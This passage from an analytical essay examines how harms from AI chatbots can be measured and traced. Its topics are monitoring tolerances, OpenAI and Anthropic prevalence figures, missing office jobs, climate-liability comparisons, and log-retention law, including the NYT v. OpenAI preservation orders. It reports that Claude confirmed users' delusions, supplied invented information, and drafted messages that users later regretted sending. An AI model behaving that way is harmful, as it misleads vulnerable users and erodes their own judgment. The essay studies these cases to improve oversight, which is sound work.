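The categories have to come first. Banks could compare their operational losses only after the international Basel II rules had given them common definitions.

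Suppose the chatbot company checks a random sample of one million users each week. Over the first 12 weeks, its software flags an average of 700 people a week, and the count usually stays between 630 and 770. The company and its regulator set a tolerance of 15 percent above this baseline average, or 805 people, and a fixed ceiling of 1,000. If the weekly counts follow a bell curve, chance alone would push the count past 805 about once in 14 years.

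If the count jumps to 860 after an update, the company investigates. If it rises by 1 percent a week instead, it passes 805 in the fifteenth week. But if the company recalculates its baseline every week from the previous 12 weeks, each new count is only about 7 percent above the baseline and never exceeds the 15 percent tolerance, however long the rise continues. The company then investigates only when the count reaches the ceiling, after 36 weeks.

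A good scheme therefore needs both limits. The fixed ceiling is closer to the Bank of England's rule. It also covers products that were already harmful when monitoring began, because measuring against a baseline would count that harm as normal. Gomez and colleagues warn that, without agreed definitions, developers will in effect choose their own baselines. They also acknowledge that reliable baselines need a lot of data, most of which private companies hold.

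### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is the closest thing to a baseline for ChatGPT, and gives estimates for three kinds of distress. The last column applies them to 800 million weekly users, a figure that *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives as a minimum.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
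|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

These rows shouldn't be added because some users show more than one sign. Gomez and colleagues apply the 0.07 percent to psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts combined, which gives about 500,000 people, but in the original the suicide figure is separate and about twice as large. The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

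As with watermark detectors, a few false alarms can greatly distort the reported rate when a condition is this rare. Suppose 50 of every 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania. If the software correctly flags 40 of them and wrongly flags 30 other people, the company will report a rate of 0.07 percent. If a new version flags the same 40 but wrongly flags 60 others, the reported rate will rise to 0.10 percent even though no one's health has changed. OpenAI accepts some false positives to find more of the real cases, and it cautions that later figures may not be comparable. A company that monitored a tolerance would need to run the old and new software on the same conversations for a while to separate a change in users from a change in measurement.

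In an Anthropic study, Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the conversation would distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to act against their values. Severe cases of the first kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or supplied invented information, made up 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily.

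The team also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018 percent, users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that conflicted with their values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they then regretted. Both figures are probably too low, because the researchers could see only one conversation at a time and someone who regretted a message a week later would rarely go back and tell Claude.

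OpenAI's and Anthropic's results can't be combined into one measure of harm. OpenAI's main figures count people per week, while Anthropic's count conversations, so a person who talks to Claude 30 times a week could be counted up to 30 times. The categories "emotional attachment" and "disempowerment potential" also overlap but aren't the same.

### Why prevalence doesn't show cause

None of OpenAI's prevalence figures shows that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Mental illness exists in every society, as OpenAI points out, so a product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are unwell. If 0.06 percent of similar people who don't use ChatGPT showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, we would expect 480,000 of the 560,000 cases even without ChatGPT. The other 80,000 might be due only to who chooses to use a chatbot, a problem that also affects incident reports. If ChatGPT's users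 are generally healthier than other people, it could also be causing harm even when the two groups have equal rates.

A developer has more control over how its model replies than over who uses it, and replies are easier to test. OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. Its automated graders judged that the newer version behaved as intended in 92 percent of them, and the older one in 27 percent. Both versions took the same test, so the difference is good evidence about the model. It doesn't show how many people were better off, because OpenAI chose conversations that its models were likely to handle badly. Even clinicians agreed with each other about what counted as a good reply only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

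Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The new models alone probably don't explain the rise, because it took several months and a change in the model should have produced a sudden step. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude.

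The mix of conversations that users rate may have changed too. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, including 50 with disempowerment potential and 400 in which Claude made a simple mistake. If a better model halves the simple mistakes, and users don't rate the 200 conversations that no longer contain one, the 50 will be part of 800 instead of 1,000. Their share will rise from 5 percent to just over 6 percent, although nothing about them has changed. The rate also rose within sensitive subjects, so Sharma and colleagues could rule out the explanation that people were simply talking about those subjects more. They couldn't separate the remaining explanations.

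### The missing office jobs

Effects on employment are even harder to trace to a single AI system, because there is no conversation to examine. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than it would have if white-collar employment had kept growing along its 2005–19 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers find that the white-collar shortfall comes from companies not hiring, rather than from layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

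The size of the gap depends on the growth path used for comparison. If that path assumes white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly than the trend since 2019, the gap is only about 400,000 jobs. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon projects the 1.9 percent annual growth of 2015 to 2019 for a somewhat different group of industries and finds about three million jobs missing.

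The decline in these industries may also have causes other than AI. The report's researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the decline to late 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared. Few employers could have replaced much office work with AI by then, so something else probably started the decline, even if AI has since made it worse.

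The best evidence for AI's involvement comes from entry-level work. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed. McKinsey's *Rethinking early-career talent in the agentic organization* cites Anthropic research that similarly found companies hiring fewer young people into some jobs that AI can partly do, with a limited effect on unemployment. We would expect this pattern if AI were taking over routine junior tasks. But the industries that adopted AI early may also have hired too many people during the pandemic, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the decline.

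Suppose better data showed that AI accounted for 500,000 of the missing jobs. To attribute some of them to one model, an investigator would need to know which models each employer used and for what work. If model A did 40 percent of the office work that employers gave to AI, its proportional share would be 200,000 jobs. But if A had never existed, many of those employers would have used a rival model instead. If nine in ten had done so, with the same effect on hiring, only 20,000 jobs would have been saved.

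Both numbers could be correct, since one measures A's share of the work and the other measures how much difference A made. A court would have to decide which to use. It would also have trouble finding a claimant, because nobody can say who would have got a job that no company advertised.

### What climate science can do that AI research can't

Climate scientists have made progress on a similar problem, in which thousands of companies contribute to one global change. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimate the economic damage that each of 111 fossil fuel companies and other producers has caused through extreme heat. They simulate global temperature with all historical emissions and again without one company's, then translate the difference into changes in each region's five hottest days of the year. Finally, they use the past relationship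 between extreme heat and economic growth to estimate the lost income.

This method attributes about 0.025°C of the more than 1°C of warming by 2020 to Chevron's emissions. Those emissions very likely cost the world between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion from 1991 to 2020. The central estimate for all 111 producers together is $28 trillion.

The method works partly because carbon dioxide mixes evenly in the atmosphere. A tonne from Chevron warms the planet about as much as a tonne emitted by anyone else at the same time, so scientists can add up emissions in one unit and subtract one company's. AI use has no such unit. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 percent of those about software. Suppose two chatbots each have a million conversations, and the rates are 8 percent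 for relationships and 1 percent for software. If nine-tenths of the first chatbot's conversations are about software and the rest about relationships, 17,000 will have this potential. If the proportions are reversed for the second, 73,000 will. Counting conversations would assign both companies the same share of the harm. Counting words, hours or revenue would produce other shares, and there is no obvious reason to prefer any of these measures.

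In their climate attribution study, Callahan and Mankin hold the global oil trade constant when they remove a company's emissions. But if Chevron had left its oil in the ground, other companies would probably have sold more. The same problem arises with AI, because employers could switch from model A to a rival. The study also counts emissions from the fuel that a company's customers burned, which is as much a choice about responsibility as a scientific finding.

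Courts have been slower to accept the approach than its supporters hoped. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer in Peru, sued the German energy company RWE because melting glaciers threatened to flood his home. He asked RWE to pay roughly €17,000, which was 0.38 percent of the cost of protection and matched the company's estimated share of industrial emissions. A court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2016. According to the law firm Ashurst, the judges thought emissions mixed so thoroughly that nobody could attribute a particular harm to a particular emitter.

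In May 2025, the appeal court in Hamm rejected the argument that RWE's share of emissions was negligible. According to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*, the judges compared RWE's share with those of other emitters and found it substantial. They also held that RWE could be liable even though its power stations were lawful. But Lliuya still lost, because the court's experts put the chance of a flood threatening his home within 30 years at only 1 percent.

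Because he lost on the facts, the court's reasoning about liability doesn't bind other courts, and Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) suggests that it may matter less than campaigners think. No climate suit had led to liability damages by May 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025). For AI, the decision helps someone who can already show how much one company contributed to a definite injury. The missing office jobs are not a definite injury, and no one can show how much one company contributed to them.

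### Three ways to get better evidence

One reply is that AI allows experiments that the climate doesn't, because a developer can delay a new model for half its users. If Anthropic had released its May 2025 models to a random half of Claude's users and kept the other half on the old models for three months, it could have separated the models' effect from that of users' growing willingness to confide. Such a planned version of the natural experiments described earlier would reveal only effects that appear before everyone has the new model. Three months might be long enough to detect dependence on a chatbot, but it is far too short to show what happens to a generation of graduates who can't find first jobs.

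Regional bans can last longer and affect whole labour markets. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, which was too short to reveal much about hiring, and determined users could get around the block. A longer ban on a single model would show what difference that model makes when employers can switch to its rivals. A ban on all models would show AI's total effect but reveal little about any one company's share. Governments also usually have reasons for banning products, so places with and without a ban may have differed before it began.

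Exposure data is the most practical of these sources. Researchers already estimate which jobs AI could affect. PYMNTS's *MIT Says AI Could Replace Nearly 12% of US Workforce* describes one such measure, the Iceberg Index, which estimates that AI could technically do work worth about $1.2 trillion in wages. Visible adoption in computing and technology covered only about $211 billion. The $1.2 trillion figure measures what AI could do, so it can't establish which employers have used AI, let alone which company's AI they used.

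Developers could publish how much work their models do in each industry and region, without naming customers. Researchers could then test whether entry-level hiring fell further where model A was common than where its rivals were. They would still need to adjust carefully for differences between employers that chose different models, but this would be much better than inferring AI's effect from a shortfall of 1.5 million jobs.

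### Regulation and taxes instead

Many people would say courts are the wrong place to deal with slow social change. A judge dismissed New York's case against five oil companies in 2018 because he thought judges shouldn't make climate policy. RWE (2025) argues that civil liability for global climate change would have unforeseeable consequences for German industry. RWE has an interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable. A court hears about the injury in the case before it, while a legislature can also consider benefits such as cheaper services and new kinds of work, and the effects on everyone else.

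This view is persuasive for jobs. Lliuya could rely on a law that protects property, but nobody owns a job they never had, and an employer usually does nothing wrong by hiring fewer people. Public policy can also help without settling what caused the harm. Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, wants governments to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in areas such as caregiving and education, rather than rely on cash payments for people who lose work, as Irwin and Brown report. RAISE US concentrates on training and helping people change jobs, with support from about two dozen large companies and philanthropies, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). A graduate who can't find work because of high interest rates would benefit from these measures as much as one whose job went to an AI system.

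Like a flat levy for a compensation fund, a tax at one rate on every developer's revenue gives developers little reason to make their products less harmful. Legislators could vary the rate by type of use, but they would then need some of the same evidence that courts lack.

That drawback matters less for jobs than for mental health. A model that does office work well is doing what its developer and customers intended, so it isn't clear what a developer should change to avoid the tax. A chatbot that confirms delusions is faulty, and its developer can repair it. Regulators therefore have good reason to monitor psychological harm against a tolerance and to require repairs when a model's replies get worse. People with records of their conversations should still be able to sue, because a tolerance limits how many people are harmed but doesn't compensate them.

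## What to log and how long to keep it

People who sue over a chatbot's replies need a record of the conversation. Most of the methods described so far also depend on records. An investigator needs the original input and the original version of the model to replay a failure, and needs to know which version wrote each output to compare two versions. Companies have to start keeping these records before anyone suspects a harm.

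### Tracing one false allergy

This example uses Scribe, the invented model from the discussion of incident reports. On 3 March, a doctor at Northfield Clinic uses Scribe 4.2 to write up a consultation, and the note lists a penicillin allergy that the patient doesn't have. On 19 May, a hospital gives her a less suitable drug because of the note, and the error is discovered. Scribe's developer runs the model on its own servers, the clinic is the deployer, and the doctor is the user.

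The table gives a minimal record for the note. Two of its entries are **hashes**, short codes that software calculates from a file. A file's code stays the same unless the file changes, even by one word, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code alone.

| Record | Entry for this note | What nobody can tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and request number | 3 March, 10:42, request 88213 | Which log entry belongs to the note |
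| Exact model version | Scribe 4.2, build 7 | Whether an update introduced the error |
| Instructions and settings | Clinic's template, default settings | Whether the template prompted the error |
| Input | Hash of the recording | Whether a recording produced later is the original |
| Output | Hash of the draft | Whether someone changed the draft afterwards |
| Tool calls | Looked up the patient's history | Whether the allergy came from another system |
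| Account and deployer | Northfield Clinic, doctor 14 | Which other notes to check |
| Safeguards triggered | Low-confidence warning, dismissed | Whether the doctor had a warning |

The investigator starts with the clinic's files, which contain Scribe's draft, the note the doctor signed, and the request number. The developer uses the number to find its log entry, which gives the model version and the hash of the draft. If the clinic's draft matches that hash and contains the allergy, Scribe put it there. If the allergy appears only in the signed note, the doctor or the clinic's software added it. The tool calls might show that Scribe looked up the patient's history and received someone else's allergies, in which case the records system was at fault.

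The trace can fail if any of the three records is missing. Without the clinic's request number, the developer would have to search by account and time, and might find 30 notes from that morning. Without the developer's log, the investigator would have to guess the version from the date. Without the recording, which is on the doctor's phone, nobody could be sure that Scribe had made the allergy up. A test could prove that the patient isn't allergic to penicillin, but she might still have told the doctor she was, because many people wrongly believe they are.

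In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) expect information about AI incidents to be scattered in this way. They compare AI with pesticides, where American authorities piece together evidence from farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and laboratories. If every party kept the same request number, piecing together the evidence would be much easier for AI than it is for pesticides.

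A version number is useful only if the developer also keeps that version of the model and a history of its training and testing. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point to aviation, where the DO-178C standard requires companies to document software so that auditors can trace it throughout its life cycle. They argue that this has helped aviation companies innovate by reducing uncertainty about liability.

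### Identifying agents and detecting altered logs

An AI agent that books flights or moves money also leaves traces in other companies' systems, where its actions may look like a person's. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, much as each aircraft has its own registration. Anyone dealing with an agent could use its identifier to look up what kind of system it was and whom to contact about a malfunction. If an agent emptied a customer's account, the bank could pass the identifier to an investigator, who would take it to the company running the agent.

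Companies have adopted part of this idea. In 2025, OpenAI began signing the requests that its ChatGPT agent sent to websites, so that a site could confirm they came from OpenAI. The signature doesn't identify the user or the session, so an investigator would still need OpenAI's logs.

A company under investigation has a reason to alter its logs. An **append-only log** makes changes detectable because each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite every later entry. A computer could do that in seconds, so the company also needs to send the latest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator, every day. It then can't rewrite anything from before the last hash it sent without being caught. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to detect fraudulent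 website certificates.

An append-only log can't show whether an entry was true when the company wrote it, or whether the company left entries out. Signed receipts would help with missing entries. If Scribe's developer sent the clinic a signed receipt with every note, giving the request number, the model version and the hash of the draft, the developer couldn't later deny having produced that draft.

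### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. High-risk systems include hiring tools but usually not general-purpose chatbots.

The Act lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition cameras, and the exact model version isn't one of them. Logs for these systems must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result.

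Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Providers and deployers only have to keep the logs under their own control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, these now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the use.

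The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a diffuse harm. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, and late in 2026 the two sides were still arguing about whose applications Workday's AI features had scored. Under the EU's new product liability rules, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. A company that kept its logs for only six months could lawfully have deleted them before that person sued.

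Technical standards are meant to supply the detail the Act leaves out. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that neither the international standard on AI logging nor its European counterpart was final. iTeh, a standards distributor, lists June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of the international standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), less than six months before the first logging duties apply. IAPP finds that most medium-sized companies that deploy AI have retention policies, but often can't prove that these cover the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

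California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois cover safety frameworks and incident reports but set no minimum period for keeping users' conversations. California also requires AI-generated images, video and audio to carry a unique identifier, but the identifier can't be used to trace the content if the provider has deleted the matching log. The state's employment rules are stricter. Since October 2025, they have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, which would be long enough for many claims like Mobley's.

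American courts also expect a company to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, an obligation known as a litigation hold. A federal judge can penalise a party that loses electronic evidence it should have kept, most severely if the party meant to deprive the other side of that evidence.

### What providers keep, and what it costs

*How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025) describes how long OpenAI kept data as of June 2025. When people deleted a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI removed it from its systems within 30 days unless it had a legal or security reason to keep it. OpenAI removed the inputs and outputs of businesses using its API from its logs after 30 days, or never logged them if the business had a zero-retention contract. Later that year, Anthropic announced that it would keep consumers' chats for up to five years if the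 consumers allowed it to train models on them. How long an injured person's conversation survives may therefore depend on a privacy setting chosen for other reasons.

If Scribe's developer deleted its logs after 30 days, the entry for 3 March would disappear on 2 April, nearly seven weeks before anyone noticed the false allergy. Under a zero-retention contract, the developer would keep no content, and the clinic would have to keep everything itself. A clinic might want such a contract because it handles medical data.

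Storage costs don't explain such short periods. The estimates below are for a hypothetical provider with a billion conversations and 100 million generated images a day. They assume storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, roughly what cloud companies charge, and that the provider keeps each record for a year.

| What the provider keeps | Size of each record | Total held | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
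| Minimal record with hashes | 500 bytes | 183 terabytes | $44,000 |
| Full text of conversations | 10 kilobytes | 3,650 terabytes | $876,000 |
| Generated images | 1 megabyte | 36,500 terabytes | $8.8 million |

Two backup copies would triple these figures, and long agent sessions could add several million dollars. A company of that size could still afford the storage. Protecting the data, searching it and answering legal demands for it would probably cost more than storing it. The most serious objection to keeping logs is privacy, because people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else.

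### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build AI products. A dozen similar cases later joined it before one judge in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how it used their work, and in January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was deleting some of them.

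Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything, and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do this without a court order. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, then ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

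OpenAI objected that the order was far too broad. Lightcap called it an overreach based on speculation that the publishers might find something useful, and said it conflicted with the company's promises to users. The order affected most consumers and API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or businesses with zero-retention contracts.

District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's challenge in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. This is plausible, but people also delete chats about their health or their marriages, which have little to do with the newspapers' copyright claims.

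The two sides agreed to end the arrangement, and the court approved their agreement in October. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to keep deleted chats, effective 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to continue preserving chats from accounts linked to about 90 website domains that the publishers had named. This order is much narrower than the original because it covers the accounts most likely to matter and leaves out nearly all others.

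The court separately ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats. OpenAI had offered to search its logs and produce only conversations involving the publishers' work. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein upheld Wang's rejection of that offer in January 2026. The other chats are still useful because calculating how often ChatGPT copies articles requires knowing how often it doesn't. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) lists three safeguards that Wang thought met the privacy concerns: the sample was a small fraction of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited how the parties could use the data.

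OpenAI drew the sample at random from chats from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Those dates are before the preservation order, so the sample probably lacks most of the chats that users had deleted. If Stein was right about why some people delete chats, the sample understates the amount of copying.

PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its expert found 24 verbatim copies of the publishers' text in the 20 million chats, or about one per 830,000 chats. If the full logs contained 20 billion similar chats, we would expect about 24,000 copies, with a 95 percent range of roughly 15,000 to 36,000. A de-identified sample can therefore give a good estimate of a rare event's total, but it would almost certainly not contain any particular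 user's conversation.

The sample may also mix periods with different risks. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Comparing copying before and after the filter was introduced could show how much difference it made.

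The dispute over deletion continued in July 2026, when the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and hiding for two years that it had tools to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They argue that an OpenAI employee's testimony contradicts the company's earlier claims (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). It is too early to take a side, since OpenAI calls the allegations "blatantly false" (World IP Review, *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*) and no ruling has been reported.

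### Ways to keep less

A provider could keep hashes of its model's outputs for years and delete the text after a month. Someone with an exact copy of an output could then prove that it came from the provider's model, and the log entry would give the version and account. But the hash won't match if someone has edited the text, and it can't help a victim who kept no copy. An investigator also can't search hashes for other victims or replay a conversation from them. Short messages need extra protection, because an outsider could guess one, such as "Yes, you should leave him", calculate its hash and look for a match. Mixing a secret random number into each hash prevents this.

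Hashes can also make an append-only log compatible with deletion. If the log contains only hashes and the text is stored elsewhere, the provider can delete a conversation without breaking the chain.

Sealed storage preserves much more evidence, and an investigator who gets permission can see almost all of it. OpenAI kept the chats covered by the order in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. Sealed storage protects users less than deletion would, because a court can order the company to open the archive and a hacker can try to break in. Splitting the key between the company and a regulator would at least prevent either from opening the archive alone.

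Short retention with a litigation hold works well for harms that people notice quickly, but often fails for those that take longer to notice. Suppose Scribe's developer keeps full logs for 30 days and imposes a hold on 19 May, when the false allergy is discovered. The hold saves every log entry since 19 April, which may help other patients, but the entry from 3 March has already been deleted.

Companies can also keep summaries of conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's version. A Claude model extracts the main features of each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar conversations, and a model writes a description of each group. The system discards groups that are too small, so analysts see only broad patterns and how common they are. These summaries work well for detecting slow changes across a population, such as a rise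 in conversations that encourage delusions. They are poor evidence about an individual, and they can miss rare harms. If the minimum group were 1,000 users, a fault that injured 300 people might never appear. If the provider has deleted the conversations, nobody can go back to them to answer a question that the summaries don't cover.

Combining these options would probably serve investigators better than any one alone. A provider could keep full text for 90 days, a random de-identified sample for several years, and the minimal record with hashes for as long as people can sue. After a complaint, it would stop deleting logs from the account concerned and from others using the same model version. In the Scribe case, the full entry would still exist on 19 May. If the error surfaced a year later, investigators could still use the developer's hash to verify the clinic's copy of the draft.

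Even the minimal record can reveal private information, such as the fact that someone used an addiction counselling app at three in the morning, whatever the conversation was about. Long retention is easier to justify for a hiring tool, whose decisions people may need to challenge, than for a companion chatbot.

### Models on private machines

When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer, no provider has a log of its use. A criminal user has no reason to keep one, though police may recover files from a seized machine. A cloud company may know who rented a computer and when, but not what the model wrote.

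An organisation that runs its own model can keep excellent records. If Northfield Clinic ran an open-weight transcription model on its own servers, it would control the model version, the settings and every draft. It might have better evidence than a clinic whose supplier had a zero-retention contract. But each clinic would have only its own records, so none could see that the same false allergy was appearing at 40 others. The model's developer, unlike a central provider, couldn't see it either.

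Other companies' records can fill part of the gap when a private model acts on the internet. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies providing tools and services could help make privately run agents visible. A bank, for example, might let an AI agent make payments only if it carried an identifier linked to a known person or business. The bank would then have a record even if the agent's owner kept none. But its records wouldn't identify an agent that passed as a human customer, or a model that only wrote a fraudulent letter. To trace the letter, an investigator would have to rely on the derivation tests described earlier.
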